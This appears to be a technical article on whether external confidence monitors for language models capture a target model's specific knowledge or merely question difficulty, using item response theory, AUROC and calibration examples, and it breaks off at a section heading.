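# Whether external confidence monitors track a model's own knowledge or only question difficulty

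## What an external confidence monitor is and what it might be tracking

An external confidence monitor is a model that estimates the probability that another model, called the target, has answered a question correctly. Developers build the monitor from a record of questions the target has answered, with each answer marked right or wrong, and use it on questions where nobody has marked the target's answer. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

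Language models give wrong answers in much the same tone as right ones. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes a physician who asks GPT whether two drugs interact and gets a confident, mistaken reply, with nothing in the output to flag the error. One remedy is to ask the target model how sure it is. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper on anticipating when AI systems will fail, lists drawbacks to this approach. The target has to run on every question before it can report its confidence, it can draw only on its own training data, and the goal of reporting confidence well can conflict with the goal of answering well. Other methods rely on the model's internal probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models tend to hide. An external monitor can avoid the drawbacks of self-reporting and work without those probabilities.

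Some questions are hard for nearly every model. A monitor that has learned to recognize them will give low scores where the target fails, so its results will look good even if it would have given the same scores to any other target.

### How researchers build one

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) used a typical set-up in *Generalized Correctness Models*. One of their target models was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. It answered questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering academic and professional subjects. Each reply was usually about a paragraph long, and a judge model with the answer key marked it as correct or wrong. The researchers then trained a second model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, on close to 10,000 of the marked replies. Given the question, the target's name and the reply, Qwen3-8B learned to output "yes" if the reply was correct and "no" if it was wrong. The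 probability it gave to "yes" served as its confidence score. The researchers then used it to score about 3,500 replies to questions not used in its training, and compared the scores with the marks.

The marks can also reflect how often a model gets a question right. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly on one attempt and miss it on the next. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict their own success, and had each model answer every question 30 times. A question with 20 correct attempts went into the training data as 20 examples of knowing the answer and 10 of not knowing it, which pushed the prediction towards two thirds.

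A footnote in that paper describes a problem that recurs throughout the subject. The model could be learning "how hard is this question in general?" instead of the intended "do I know the answer to this?" The goal is more ambitious for an external monitor, which has to learn whether another model, the target, knows the answer. In all of this work, "knowing" an answer is shorthand for reliably producing it.

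### What the monitor gets to see

Monitors differ in their inputs, and the input limits what a monitor could possibly pick up.

An assessor receives the question and sometimes a description of the target model, but not the target's answer. It can therefore run before the target does, which lets an operator skip a question or send it to a different model. However, an assessor cannot detect an error in a particular answer.

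Other monitors run after the model has answered. One version of Xiao and colleagues' monitor received the question and the bare answer, which on MMLU is a single letter. Their main version also received the full response, including its working and wording, so it could distinguish "I believe the answer is 4" from "4". Hayes and colleagues' monitor takes the question, the full response and, where available, the target's name.

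Another group of predictors uses hidden states, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each layer of the network recalculates these lists and mixes in information from earlier tokens. By the end of the question, the last token's list reflects much of the question and perhaps also whether the network has found an answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe as a small classifier that reads hidden states without changing the network. Often it is just a weighted sum that a formula turns into a probability. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses two reading points: the last token of the question, before any of the answer exists, and the last token of the answer.

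A self-probe uses the target's own hidden states to predict whether the target will be right. A peer probe makes the same prediction from the hidden states of another model that has processed the same question. A self-probe is not fully external, because it requires access to the target's internals. It still belongs in the comparison, since the target's hidden states are the obvious place to look for information that outsiders lack.

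### Where a good score can come from

A monitor that separates right answers from wrong ones well may do so partly by tracking how difficult the questions are. Kadavath and colleagues give this example of an obscure question: "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" A monitor can predict that a small language model will miss it without any information about the answer (Idaho), because the wording suggests a fact that few documents mention. The prediction would be the same for any small model, and it would often be right.

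The monitor may also have the right answer stored in its own weights. Suppose the question is who the third president of the United States was, and the target answers James Monroe. A monitor that has stored Thomas Jefferson as the answer can give this reply a low score, and would do so whichever model or person wrote it. This is a useful ability to grade answers, but only a monitor that sees the target's answer can use it this directly.

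The remaining factor is model-specific knowledge, meaning what the target knows or lacks beyond what its overall ability and the question's difficulty would predict. Kadavath and colleagues also include the question of which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. Half of all models of a certain strength might get this right, while the target, a model of the same strength, knows very little about musical theatre because of a gap in its training text. If a monitor has seen the target miss several theatre questions, and gives it a low score here but gives equally strong models a middling one, the monitor has learned something specific to the target.

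A monitor can learn that its target gets 60% of questions right while another model gets 80%, and lower all its scores for the target accordingly. This uses information about the target, but only its overall ability, which doesn't help identify which 40% of questions it will get wrong. Item response theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, gives each model one number for ability and each question one for difficulty, so researchers can specify exactly what part of a model's performance these numbers don't explain.

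Phrasing doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. A monitor that relies on wording may have learned a general rule, such as that hedged replies are wrong more often whoever writes them, or a habit of one particular target, such as padding its replies when it is guessing. In both cases the wording reveals something about the target's state, which is one reason monitors that read full responses are harder to interpret than assessors.

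*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) treats a hidden state as a mixture of public features, which any model could extract from the question (its subject, the sort of names in it), and private ones, such as whether this particular model retrieved the fact. But a peer model has private features too. If the peer and the target tend to fail on the same questions, the peer's failure to retrieve a fact is a fair sign that the target will fail as well. A peer probe can then match a self-probe without access to the target, so a match doesn't show that the target's hidden states hold nothing private.

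### AUROC and calibration error

Researchers mostly judge monitors by two numbers. The first, AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), measures how well a monitor ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher score. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half. If a monitor gives 0.9 and 0.6 to two correct answers and 0.7 and 0.3 to two wrong ones, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all four would leave it at 0.75.

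Calibration error measures whether a reader can take the scores at face value. The usual recipe sorts answers into groups with similar scores, finds the gap in each group between the average score and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps with larger groups counting for more:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × | share correct in group b − average score in group b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. If ten answers score 0.9 and seven of them are right, the gap is 0.2. If another ten score 0.6 and six are right, the gap is zero. Over all twenty answers, the calibration error is 0.1.

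A monitor can get a perfect calibration error without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the standard example of a monitor that always states the target's overall accuracy. Its average confidence is exactly right, but every answer receives the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. This is why papers tend to report both calibration error and AUROC.

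Reporting both reveals when a monitor always gives the same guess, but not when it has learned only question difficulty. Suppose that on a ten-question test, a population of other models has an 80% success rate on the five easy questions and 20% on the five hard ones. The monitor repeats those rates, so it is a difficulty-only baseline. Targets A and B are two equally strong models.

| Question | Monitor's score | Target A | Target B |
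|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (easy) | 0.8 | right | right |
| 4 (easy) | 0.8 | right | wrong |
| 5 (easy) | 0.8 | wrong | right |
| 6 (hard) | 0.2 | right | wrong |
| 7 (hard) | 0.2 | wrong | right |
| 8, 9, 10 (hard) | 0.2 | wrong | wrong |

Target A gets four of the five easy questions right and one of the five hard ones, so the monitor's scores match the success rates and its calibration error is zero. Pairing each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones gives 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 16 pairs, the same score in 8 and the lower score in 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. The results for target B are the same. The monitor therefore looks accurate and well calibrated for both models with the same set of scores, and no one could tell from those scores which model it was watching.

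Questions 4 to 7 are the disagreement subset, the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. On these questions, target A's right answers score 0.8 and 0.2, and so do its wrong answers. The AUROC on this subset is 0.5, so the scores separate A's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

The example's result does not depend on its small size. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) set up a general version in which each question has a difficulty d, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target is right with probability 1 − d. The monitor outputs 1 − d without using the answer, so it is perfectly calibrated by construction. Its scores s have density 2s among right answers and 2(1 − s) among wrong ones, so the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one is the integral of 2s(2s − s²) from 0 to 1, which is 5/6, or about 0.83.

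That figure depends on the spread of difficulty in the test. The same monitor would score 0.5 if every question were equally hard, and 1 if half were trivial and half impossible. An AUROC of 0.8 is therefore little evidence of model-specific knowledge without the score of a difficulty-only baseline on the same questions. Switching to the Brier score, the average squared gap between score and outcome, doesn't help much, although *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends it as resistant to constant guessing. On the ten questions above, a constant guess of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, and the difficulty-only monitor improves this to 0.16 (lower is better) using difficulty alone.

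### Where the difference matters

One use for a monitor is to decide which answers a person should check. One of the users Alkiek and colleagues have in mind is a clinician who runs a small model on local hardware and is sent the queries it seems likely to get wrong. If the scores track only difficulty, the clinician receives the hard questions. These include many of the errors, so the system may well still be useful. But the clinician would not be shown mistakes like target A's on question 5, an easy question with a high score that this particular model gets wrong.

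The other use is to notice when a particular model has gone wrong. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that led to six weeks of complaints about quality, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The underlying model's weights had not changed. Assuming users' requests stayed about as hard as before, an assessor that had learned only difficulty would have given the same scores throughout. A monitor that read and could grade the answers might have detected a drop in quality without any information specific to Claude. This requires the monitor to tell good answers from bad ones, which is less certain when the target is the stronger model.

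## What item response theory predicts for a monitor that knows only difficulty

A wrong answer on a school test may come from a weak student, a hard question or a gap in knowledge particular to that student. Item response theory estimates student ability and question difficulty from a table of results and treats the rest as chance. Most large school surveys, such as PISA, rely on it (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Item Response Theory*). For language models, the table is called a response table and has a row for each model and a column for each question, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

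### The Rasch model

The simplest version of the theory dates from 1960 and bears the name of Georg Rasch, of the University of Copenhagen:

P(model i answers question j correctly) = σ(θ_i − d_j)

Here θ_i (theta) is the ability of model i and d_j is the difficulty of question j. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 0.5, σ(2.2) is about 0.9 and σ(−2.2) is about 0.1. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty therefore has an even chance of answering correctly. The probability depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave it unchanged, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

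Rasch fitted the model to intelligence tests in which people completed number sequences and analyzed geometric figures. In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, Rasch set the odds of a right answer equal to the person's ability times the question's easiness. Taking logarithms gives the subtraction above. Rasch admitted that splitting the odds into just two factors "may seem rather bold". The model also assumes that, once ability and difficulty are fixed, success on one question is independent of success on another.

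Under the Rasch model, σ is increasing, so every target model, weak or strong, has a better chance on a question with a lower d. Ranking questions by any target's true chance of success therefore gives the same order as ranking them by difficulty. No monitor that predicts before the target answers can expect a higher AUROC than this ranking gives, so a single monitor that ranks questions by difficulty achieves the highest possible expected AUROC for every target.

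The target's past record doesn't help either. Rasch showed that once the number of right answers is known, the pattern of which questions were right adds nothing to the estimate of a person's ability. A monitor that studied thousands of the target's marked answers could learn only the difficulty of the questions and the target's overall ability, and knowing that ability can't improve the order of the scores.

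### Two ways to extend it

Some questions separate strong test takers from weak ones more sharply than others. The two-parameter model gives each question a second number, its discrimination a_j:

P(correct) = σ(a_j(θ_i − d_j))

When a_j is large, the chance of success rises steeply as ability increases near the question's difficulty. Allan Birnbaum set out this form in the 1968 chapter *Some Latent Trait Models*, which treats the Rasch model as the special case where every a_j is the same. The chapter also checks whether a_j differs between real questions. In five language tests taken by 3,805 people, the correlation between success on a question and the total score varied across questions at least five times as much as sampling error would explain.

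When questions differ in discrimination (a), their ranking by chance of a correct answer can differ between models. Take two questions of difficulty 0, one with a = 2 and the other with a = 0.5. A model of ability 1 has an 88% chance on the first and 62% on the second. A model of ability −1 has a 12% chance on the first and 38% on the second, so the order is reversed. But two models of equal ability still have identical chances on every question, so a monitor has only one number to learn about its target. This is also true of the three-parameter model, which adds a floor for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

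Model-specific knowledge needs a term that belongs to a particular pairing of model and question. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, use this form:

P(correct) = σ(θ_i − d_j + p_i·f_j)

The symbol f_j is a list of k numbers describing question j, such as how much it draws on history or on musical theatre. The list p_i has k matching numbers for model i, positive where the model does better than its overall ability suggests and negative where it does worse. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If the result is zero for every model and question, the formula reduces to the Rasch model. The same happens if every model has the same p, because the term then makes each question easier or harder by the same amount for all of them, so it becomes part of d_j and isn't specific to any model.

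In practice, a program estimates both lists from the response table, and nobody labels the entries. Chen and colleagues explain that the axes in such models can be rotated without changing any predicted probability. The third number in a list therefore has no fixed meaning such as "theatre". The product p_i·f_j can still improve predictions, but Wang and colleagues found only a slight improvement for 26 recent language models.

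### A test with two levels of difficulty

Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. The target has a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 30% chance for each hard one, so it gets 60% right overall. A monitor that knows only whether a question is easy or hard outputs 0.9 for easy questions and 0.3 for hard ones.

Easy questions account for 75% of the target's right answers (45 out of every 60), and hard questions account for 87.5% of its wrong answers (35 out of every 40). A randomly drawn right answer therefore has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one with probability 0.75 × 0.875 ≈ 0.656, and the two tie with probability 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.875 ≈ 0.313. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.81. Within the easy half or the hard half alone, every answer has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

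Suppose a second model has the same chances of answering correctly, and its errors are independent of the target's within each half. On easy questions, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so they agree on 82%. On hard questions, both are right 9% of the time and both are wrong 49% of the time, so they agree on 58%. Over the whole test, they agree on 70% of questions. Two models with 60% accuracy would agree on only 52% if their errors were independent across the whole test (36% both right, 16% both wrong).

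Error correlation puts this excess on a scale where 0 means the models fail independently and 1 means they always fail together. Here the models fail together on 25% of questions, compared with 16% if their failures were independent. Dividing the excess of 0.09 by the largest it could be, 0.24, gives 0.375. Two models can reach this figure without sharing any training data or blind spots, as long as they answer the same questions.

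Calibration can also mislead in the other direction. Under the Rasch model, a system one unit stronger than the target would correctly answer about 96% of the easy questions and 54% of the hard ones. The monitor's scores of 0.9 and 0.3 would then have a calibration error of about 0.15, even though no monitor could rank the questions better. So if calibration gets worse when developers move a monitor to a new target, the monitor may have learned nothing about the old target except its overall ability.

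The extra term changes the picture. Suppose half of the hard questions are about history and half about musical theatre, and let θ − d be −1.1 for all of them. Model A has p·f = +1.1 on history and −1.1 on theatre, and model B the reverse. That produces these success rates:

| Questions | Share of the test | Model A | Model B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
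| Hard, history | 25% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Hard, musical theatre | 25% | 10% | 50% | 30% |

In a population made up equally of models like A and models like B, every hard question has a 30% success rate. The difficulty-only monitor still has an AUROC of 0.81 on either model. Within the hard half, a monitor that has learned A's weakness in theatre gets 0.74, compared with 0.5 for the difficulty-only monitor. Over the whole test it gets only 0.86, because most pairs of right and wrong answers differ in difficulty, and the difficulty-only monitor already ranks those pairs well. A gain of only 0.05 on a whole test can therefore reflect a large amount of model-specific knowledge.

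Shared gaps also raise the correlation between two models' errors. Difficulty alone gave a correlation of 0.375. Two models like A, independent apart from their common weakness, have a correlation of 0.46, while A and B have 0.29. In this example, a correlation above 0.375 therefore suggests shared gaps, and one below it suggests opposite gaps.

### Gain over a difficulty-only baseline

The most direct test is the monitor's gain in AUROC over a difficulty-only baseline on the same questions. The baseline's success rates must exclude the target model. In a table of five models, the target's own answer would shift a question's success rate by 20 percentage points and leak the result into the baseline. Wang and colleagues take a similar precaution when they fit their extra term, hiding one model's result at a time and testing the prediction on it.

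A baseline measures difficulty poorly if its table covers too few models. Suppose the table for the two-level test holds only one other model, whose success rate at each level matches the target's and whose errors are independent. The target is then right on 75% of the questions the other model gets right and 37.5% of those it gets wrong. Scoring each question by the other model's result gives an AUROC of 0.69. A monitor that perfectly separated hard questions from easy ones would beat this baseline by about 0.12, even with no information about the target.

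The strength of the other models matters too. If discrimination varies between questions, weak models rank the questions wrongly for a strong target, and a monitor could beat a baseline built from them just by knowing that its target is strong. The fairest baseline uses many models of about the target's ability.

The opposite error is also possible. The baseline uses results from real models' attempts at the question, whereas an assessor has to estimate difficulty from the text. An assessor might detect some of the target's particular gaps and still lose to the baseline because it estimates difficulty poorly in general.

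### AUROC within difficulty bands

A second test is to sort the questions into bands of similar difficulty and compute AUROC separately in each. In the two-level example, the difficulty-only monitor's AUROC is exactly 0.5 in each band. Real questions vary continuously in difficulty, so some variation remains within every band, and a difficulty-only monitor can still get an AUROC above 0.5.

The size of this effect is easy to work out for the test that Xia and colleagues described, in which success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a monitor that outputs them reaches 0.83. In a band of width w with an average success rate of m, the same monitor gets

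AUROC = 0.5 + w / (12m(1 − m))

When the test is split into an easier half and a harder half, a monitor that knows only difficulty has an AUROC of 0.72 within each. When it is split into five equal bands, the monitor's AUROC is 0.57 in the middle band and 0.69 in the easiest and hardest bands. A within-band AUROC of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that a monitor tracks the model's own knowledge, unless the bands are narrow or the difficulty-only baseline has been scored in the same bands.

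Wang and colleagues similarly recommend scoring predictors of a model's success rate within each source of questions. A predictor then gets no credit for having learned that one exam is harder than another. This removes only part of the problem, because questions from one source still differ in difficulty.

The disagreement subset removes difficulty without requiring an estimate of it. Rasch showed that when exactly one of two people answers a question correctly, the question's difficulty cancels out, and the chance that the first person was right depends only on their two abilities. For models A and B, the chance that A is the correct one is σ(θ_A − θ_B) on every question, so no monitor that predicts from the question has an expected score above 0.5 on this subset. With the extra term, the chance becomes σ(θ_A − θ_B + (p_A − p_B)·f_j), which depends on the question. In the table above, A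 is right in 90% of its disagreements with B on hard history questions and in 10% of those on theatre.

The cancellation also removes knowledge gaps that A and B share, so detecting them doesn't improve a monitor's result. If discrimination varies between questions, the cancellation is exact only for models of equal ability.

### What "30% correct" means, and the noise ceiling

So far, a 30% success rate on the hard half has meant a 30% chance of success at each attempt. It could also mean that the target always answers a particular 30% of the hard questions correctly and always misses the rest. Holland (1990) distinguished these two readings of the probabilities in item response theory. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) illustrates them with an imaginary test taker, John, who has a 70% chance of completing "2 + 2" correctly. This could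 mean that John himself gets the sum right on 70% of attempts, or that 70% of people at his level always get it right and the others never do.

A response table with one attempt per question can't show whether a model firmly knows the answers to some hard questions or has the same chance of getting each one right. If each model firmly knew a random 30% of the hard questions, independently of the other models, the table would look the same as if each model had a 30% chance on every hard question, and the Rasch model would fit it just as well. A good fit rules out broad patterns, such as one model being weak on theatre questions, but it doesn't rule out firm knowledge of scattered questions.

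Only repeated attempts can distinguish the two, and these are hard to arrange with people. Rasch noted that test takers would soon recognize the questions, and Borsboom and colleagues mention the classic thought experiment of brainwashing the person between attempts. A language model, however, can start each attempt in a fresh session. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that this makes nearly independent repetitions much easier to design, though it doesn't guarantee independence.

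*Interpreting gains and losses in conceptual test using Item Response Theory* (2015), which concerns students who take the same test twice, supplies a formula for reading the results. If nothing has been learned in between, then

share of answers that go from right to wrong = S(1 − S) − V

where S is the overall success rate and V is the variance of the success probabilities across questions. An equal share goes from wrong to right. On the hard half, S(1 − S) is 0.21. If success is pure chance at each attempt, V is zero and 21% of answers change in each direction. If the target firmly knows its 30%, V is also 0.21 and no answers change.

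The highest AUROC a monitor can reach differs greatly between the two cases. If chance determines the outcomes in both halves of the test, even a monitor with perfect knowledge of the question and the target could be expected to reach only 0.81, the noise ceiling. The target would agree with its own previous run on 70% of questions, as often as it agrees with the other model in the example. If the target's knowledge is firm, it agrees with itself on 100% of questions, and a perfect monitor could reach an AUROC of 1. The gap between a model's agreement with itself and its agreement with an equally strong peer therefore indicates how much model-specific knowledge there is to find.

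Both kinds of behavior are plausible in language models. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), the model Luna Decisions scored 89.08% in each of three runs and chose the same option every time on all 1,271 questions it completed. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports low consistency among small models and uses ten repetitions per question to separate steady answering from guessing. A model with a 30% chance of being right on each attempt would give ten right answers in a row about six times in a million, while a model with a 90% chance would do so 35% of the time. Ten runs are therefore enough to expose a guess but can't establish that an answer is fully reliable.

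Researchers can estimate the ceiling by running the target many times, ranking the questions by its success rate on each, and measuring how well that ranking predicts a fresh run. With too few runs, the estimate is too low. In the pure-chance version of the example, a single earlier run predicts the next with an AUROC of 0.69, while the true ceiling is 0.81.

A high ceiling doesn't guarantee that a monitor can reach it. If a model picks the same letter every time it gets a particular question, it will be consistently right on some questions it doesn't understand, by luck. If those successes follow no pattern, a monitor trained on other questions can't predict them. The ceiling also applies only to predictions made from the question and the target's general traits. A monitor that reads the answer can exceed it, because the answer shows the outcome of the chance process.

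### Where the theory runs out

Item response theory's difficulty values can fail to carry over from one population to another, although textbooks say they don't depend on who took the test. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) list this independence among the theory's advantages, but they found mostly weak correlations when they compared difficulty values calibrated on American school students with the answers of 18 language models. On some fourth-grade history questions the correlations were negative, with models more confident of the right answer on questions that children found harder.

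The textbook property holds only if the item response model fits everyone. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object that for AI the estimated values depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks go into the table. In the example with A and B, if 90% of the population were like A, the success rate would be 46% on hard history questions and 14% on hard theatre questions. Most of A's weakness in theatre would then count as question difficulty, and a monitor that detected that weakness would gain much less over the baseline, even though neither A nor the monitor had changed. Model-specific knowledge is specific relative to some population, so a result means little unless that population is stated.

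The population of models is usually small as well. Takayama and Shimizu note that the precision of a question's estimated difficulty depends mainly on how many different models have answered it, often tens or hundreds, and that asking the same model again doesn't add a new test taker. Related models add a further problem because the usual error estimates treat them as independent.

In use, a monitor meets questions that no model has attempted. These have no difficulty value, so their difficulty has to be predicted from the text. Wang and colleagues tried five methods, all using the hidden states of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, as it processed the question. They scored the methods with Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which is 1 if the predicted order of difficulty is perfect and 0 if it is no better than chance. The method they chose reached 0.59 when its training data covered the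 same categories of question as the test, and 0.12 when the test category was missing from the training data. Within single sources, gamma fell less, from 0.39 to 0.28, so much of the loss was in predicting how hard each kind of task is on average.

Zhou and colleagues rate what a question demands before any model has tried it, so they don't need the population. They wrote 18 rubrics, mostly on a scale from 0 to 5 and above, and had a language model apply them to the question's text. For instance, a puzzle about where a character will look for a marble that somebody has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. An assessor then turns these ratings into a probability of success, which requires results from the target.

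## How far different models fail on the same questions

The results of current language models fit the Rasch model closely. Wang and colleagues gave 800 questions from 17 benchmarks to 26 models, ranging from small open models to Claude Opus 5, and marked one answer per model to each question. The subjects included coding, mathematics, trivia, spreadsheets and tool use. They fitted the Rasch formula to the results and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. The models' predicted success rates in each group matched their actual rates well.

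Each group mixes all subjects, however, so a model that is weak on trivia and strong on coding could still match its predicted rates. To look for such differences, Wang and colleagues added the extra term described above, p_i·f_j, with up to eight numbers per model and eight per question. They measured the improvement by log loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the formula gave to the actual result. Log loss is 0 for perfect prediction and 0.69 for giving every answer a 50% chance. The Rasch model reached 0.27, and the eight added dimensions lowered this to 0.24, with a margin of about 0.02 on each figure. This means the formula typically gave the actual result a 76% chance without the extra term and 79% with it.

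With eight added dimensions, nine numbers describe each question (its difficulty and eight features), and they must be estimated from only 26 results, one per model. A fit to all 26 would partly memorize the results it was meant to predict, so Wang and colleagues hid one model's result at a time and estimated the nine numbers from the other 25. The test still favored the extra term in two ways. The researchers estimated each model's ability and eight propensities on the same 800 questions they used for scoring, and no monitor in use would have 25 other models' marked answers to a new question. Adding features from the hidden states of Qwen3.5-27B made no difference.

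The masking limits which weaknesses the fit can detect. If only one of the 26 models is weak on musical theatre, the other 25 do as well on theatre questions as on any others, so their results can't be used to identify theatre questions. The fit can detect a weakness from other models' results only if it varies across several models. The hidden-state features might identify a theatre question, but 800 questions on all subjects would include few theatre questions from which to learn one model's weakness.

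Earlier work found that one or a few numbers per model describe performance across benchmarks (Burnell et al., 2023; Ilić and Gignac, 2024; Ruan et al., 2024; Ho et al., 2025; all cited by Wang et al.). But benchmark totals average over many questions, so they would show little of the scattered gaps in a model's knowledge.

Wang and colleagues make an exception for older and more varied sets of models. Their example is SPROUT, a collection of 13 models' answers to about 44,000 questions. They report that routers, which are programs that choose a model for each question, worked better on SPROUT when they chose by the question's source than when they chose by its difficulty. This suggests that those models had noticeable specialties.

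### A second test, and a misleading pattern

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested for specialties without fitting a feature list to each question. Ali gave 500 MMLU questions to 24 models from ten families and calculated how strongly success on each question correlated with success on every other. If models differ in only one skill, that skill should account for these correlations. Ali extracted the main patterns in the correlations and compared the strength of each with the strength of patterns in simulations where models had only one skill.

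The strongest pattern reflected the models' overall skill. The second was stronger than expected from the simulations, but it was related to the letter of the correct answer, not the subject matter. When Ali rearranged the options so that a correct answer moved from B to C, the pattern changed with the letter. Much of it came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four arrangements. The remaining excess over the simulations was marginal, and it depended on two pairs of near-duplicate models and perhaps on Llama-3.2-1B.

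A monitor could exploit a tendency like this. If it can work out the correct answer itself, it can learn that Llama-3.2-1B tends to be right when that answer is A and wrong otherwise. It would then beat a difficulty-only baseline by using information that is specific to the target but reveals little about what the target knows.

Ali's test would also usually miss moderate specialties. In simulations with a second skill for 125 science and technology questions, the test detected that skill in over 90% of cases when it was as strong as the first, but in only about a fifth when it was half as strong.

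### Tasks that need more than one ability

Models differ more in which harmful requests they refuse than in which trivia or mathematics questions they fail, possibly because developers set their own policies on refusals. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) used *HarmBench*, a set of harmful requests that developers use to check whether models refuse. It found that a single dimension predicted held-out responses with a log loss of 0.470, while seven dimensions based on the benchmark's categories lowered this to 0.255. The near-single ability in Wang and colleagues' data therefore shouldn't be assumed to apply to monitors that predict behavior other than correctness.

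A single ability also doesn't fully explain results on planning problems, though this finding is less informative about individual models. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 problems, with different amounts of room to reason. Predicting held-out results from a single ability gave a log loss of 0.357. Using two abilities, where strength in one could make up for weakness in the other, barely improved this, to 0.353. Log loss fell to 0.325 when the researchers instead multiplied two separate chances of success, so that a model needed both abilities.

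Wang and colleagues' extra term is additive, so it could miss a pattern like this one. But Huang and colleagues found that the second ability hardly changed with model size or longer reasoning. If it is about equal in all models, multiplying by it just caps every model's chance of success on certain problems, and most of that cap would count as question difficulty.

### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

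A response table shows that two models missed a question, but not whether they gave the same answer. Suppose the question is again who the third president of the United States was, and the target answers James Monroe. A second model would also fail if it answered either James Madison or Monroe, and to someone who has the answer key, either failure is an equally useful sign that the question is hard. But if the second model is a monitor that grades the target's reply against its own answer, and it too would have answered Monroe, it would approve the mistake.

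Models can often give the same wrong answers without all failing on the same questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A majority vote got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

The answer format affects how many questions all models appear to fail. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found almost no questions that all 67 models missed on the multiple-choice version of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but it did find some when the same material required free answers. Guessing is a likely reason. If 67 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would miss is about four in a billion, so some models can answer a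 question correctly even when none of them understands it.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models that both miss a question choose the same wrong option. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, the average across pairs of models was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

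In the same study, having the same developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on errors on Hugging Face, and having the same base architecture with 7.6 points more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for shared developer and architecture. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

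Random choice is a weak baseline, however. Test writers include wrong options that look right, and these attract many models, so a tempting option is a property of the question, much like its difficulty. Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, because strong models that all give the correct answer appear to share a mistake. Both could help explain why accurate models agree more when they fail. These models miss fewer questions through ignorance, so tempting options and faulty keys account for a larger share of their answers marked wrong.

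Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a better baseline for wrong answers that many models choose. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks five times each. For each pair, they multiplied how often both models were wrong when at least one was by how often they gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They estimated the expected value of the second quantity from the other 36 models, so a wrong answer that models generally choose no longer counts as a similarity specific to the pair. For the first, they assumed that models fail independently across the whole test, so questions that are hard for both models still raise the result.

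They then asked whether some pairs share more errors than others of similar accuracy. To measure how differently two models write, they compressed the models' replies to unrelated chat prompts, because similar texts compress better together. Pairs that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the average correlation was only −0.22. Every pair faced the same questions, so shared difficulty doesn't readily explain this pattern, which is evidence that particular models' errors are modestly linked in some other way.

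### Similarity among stronger models

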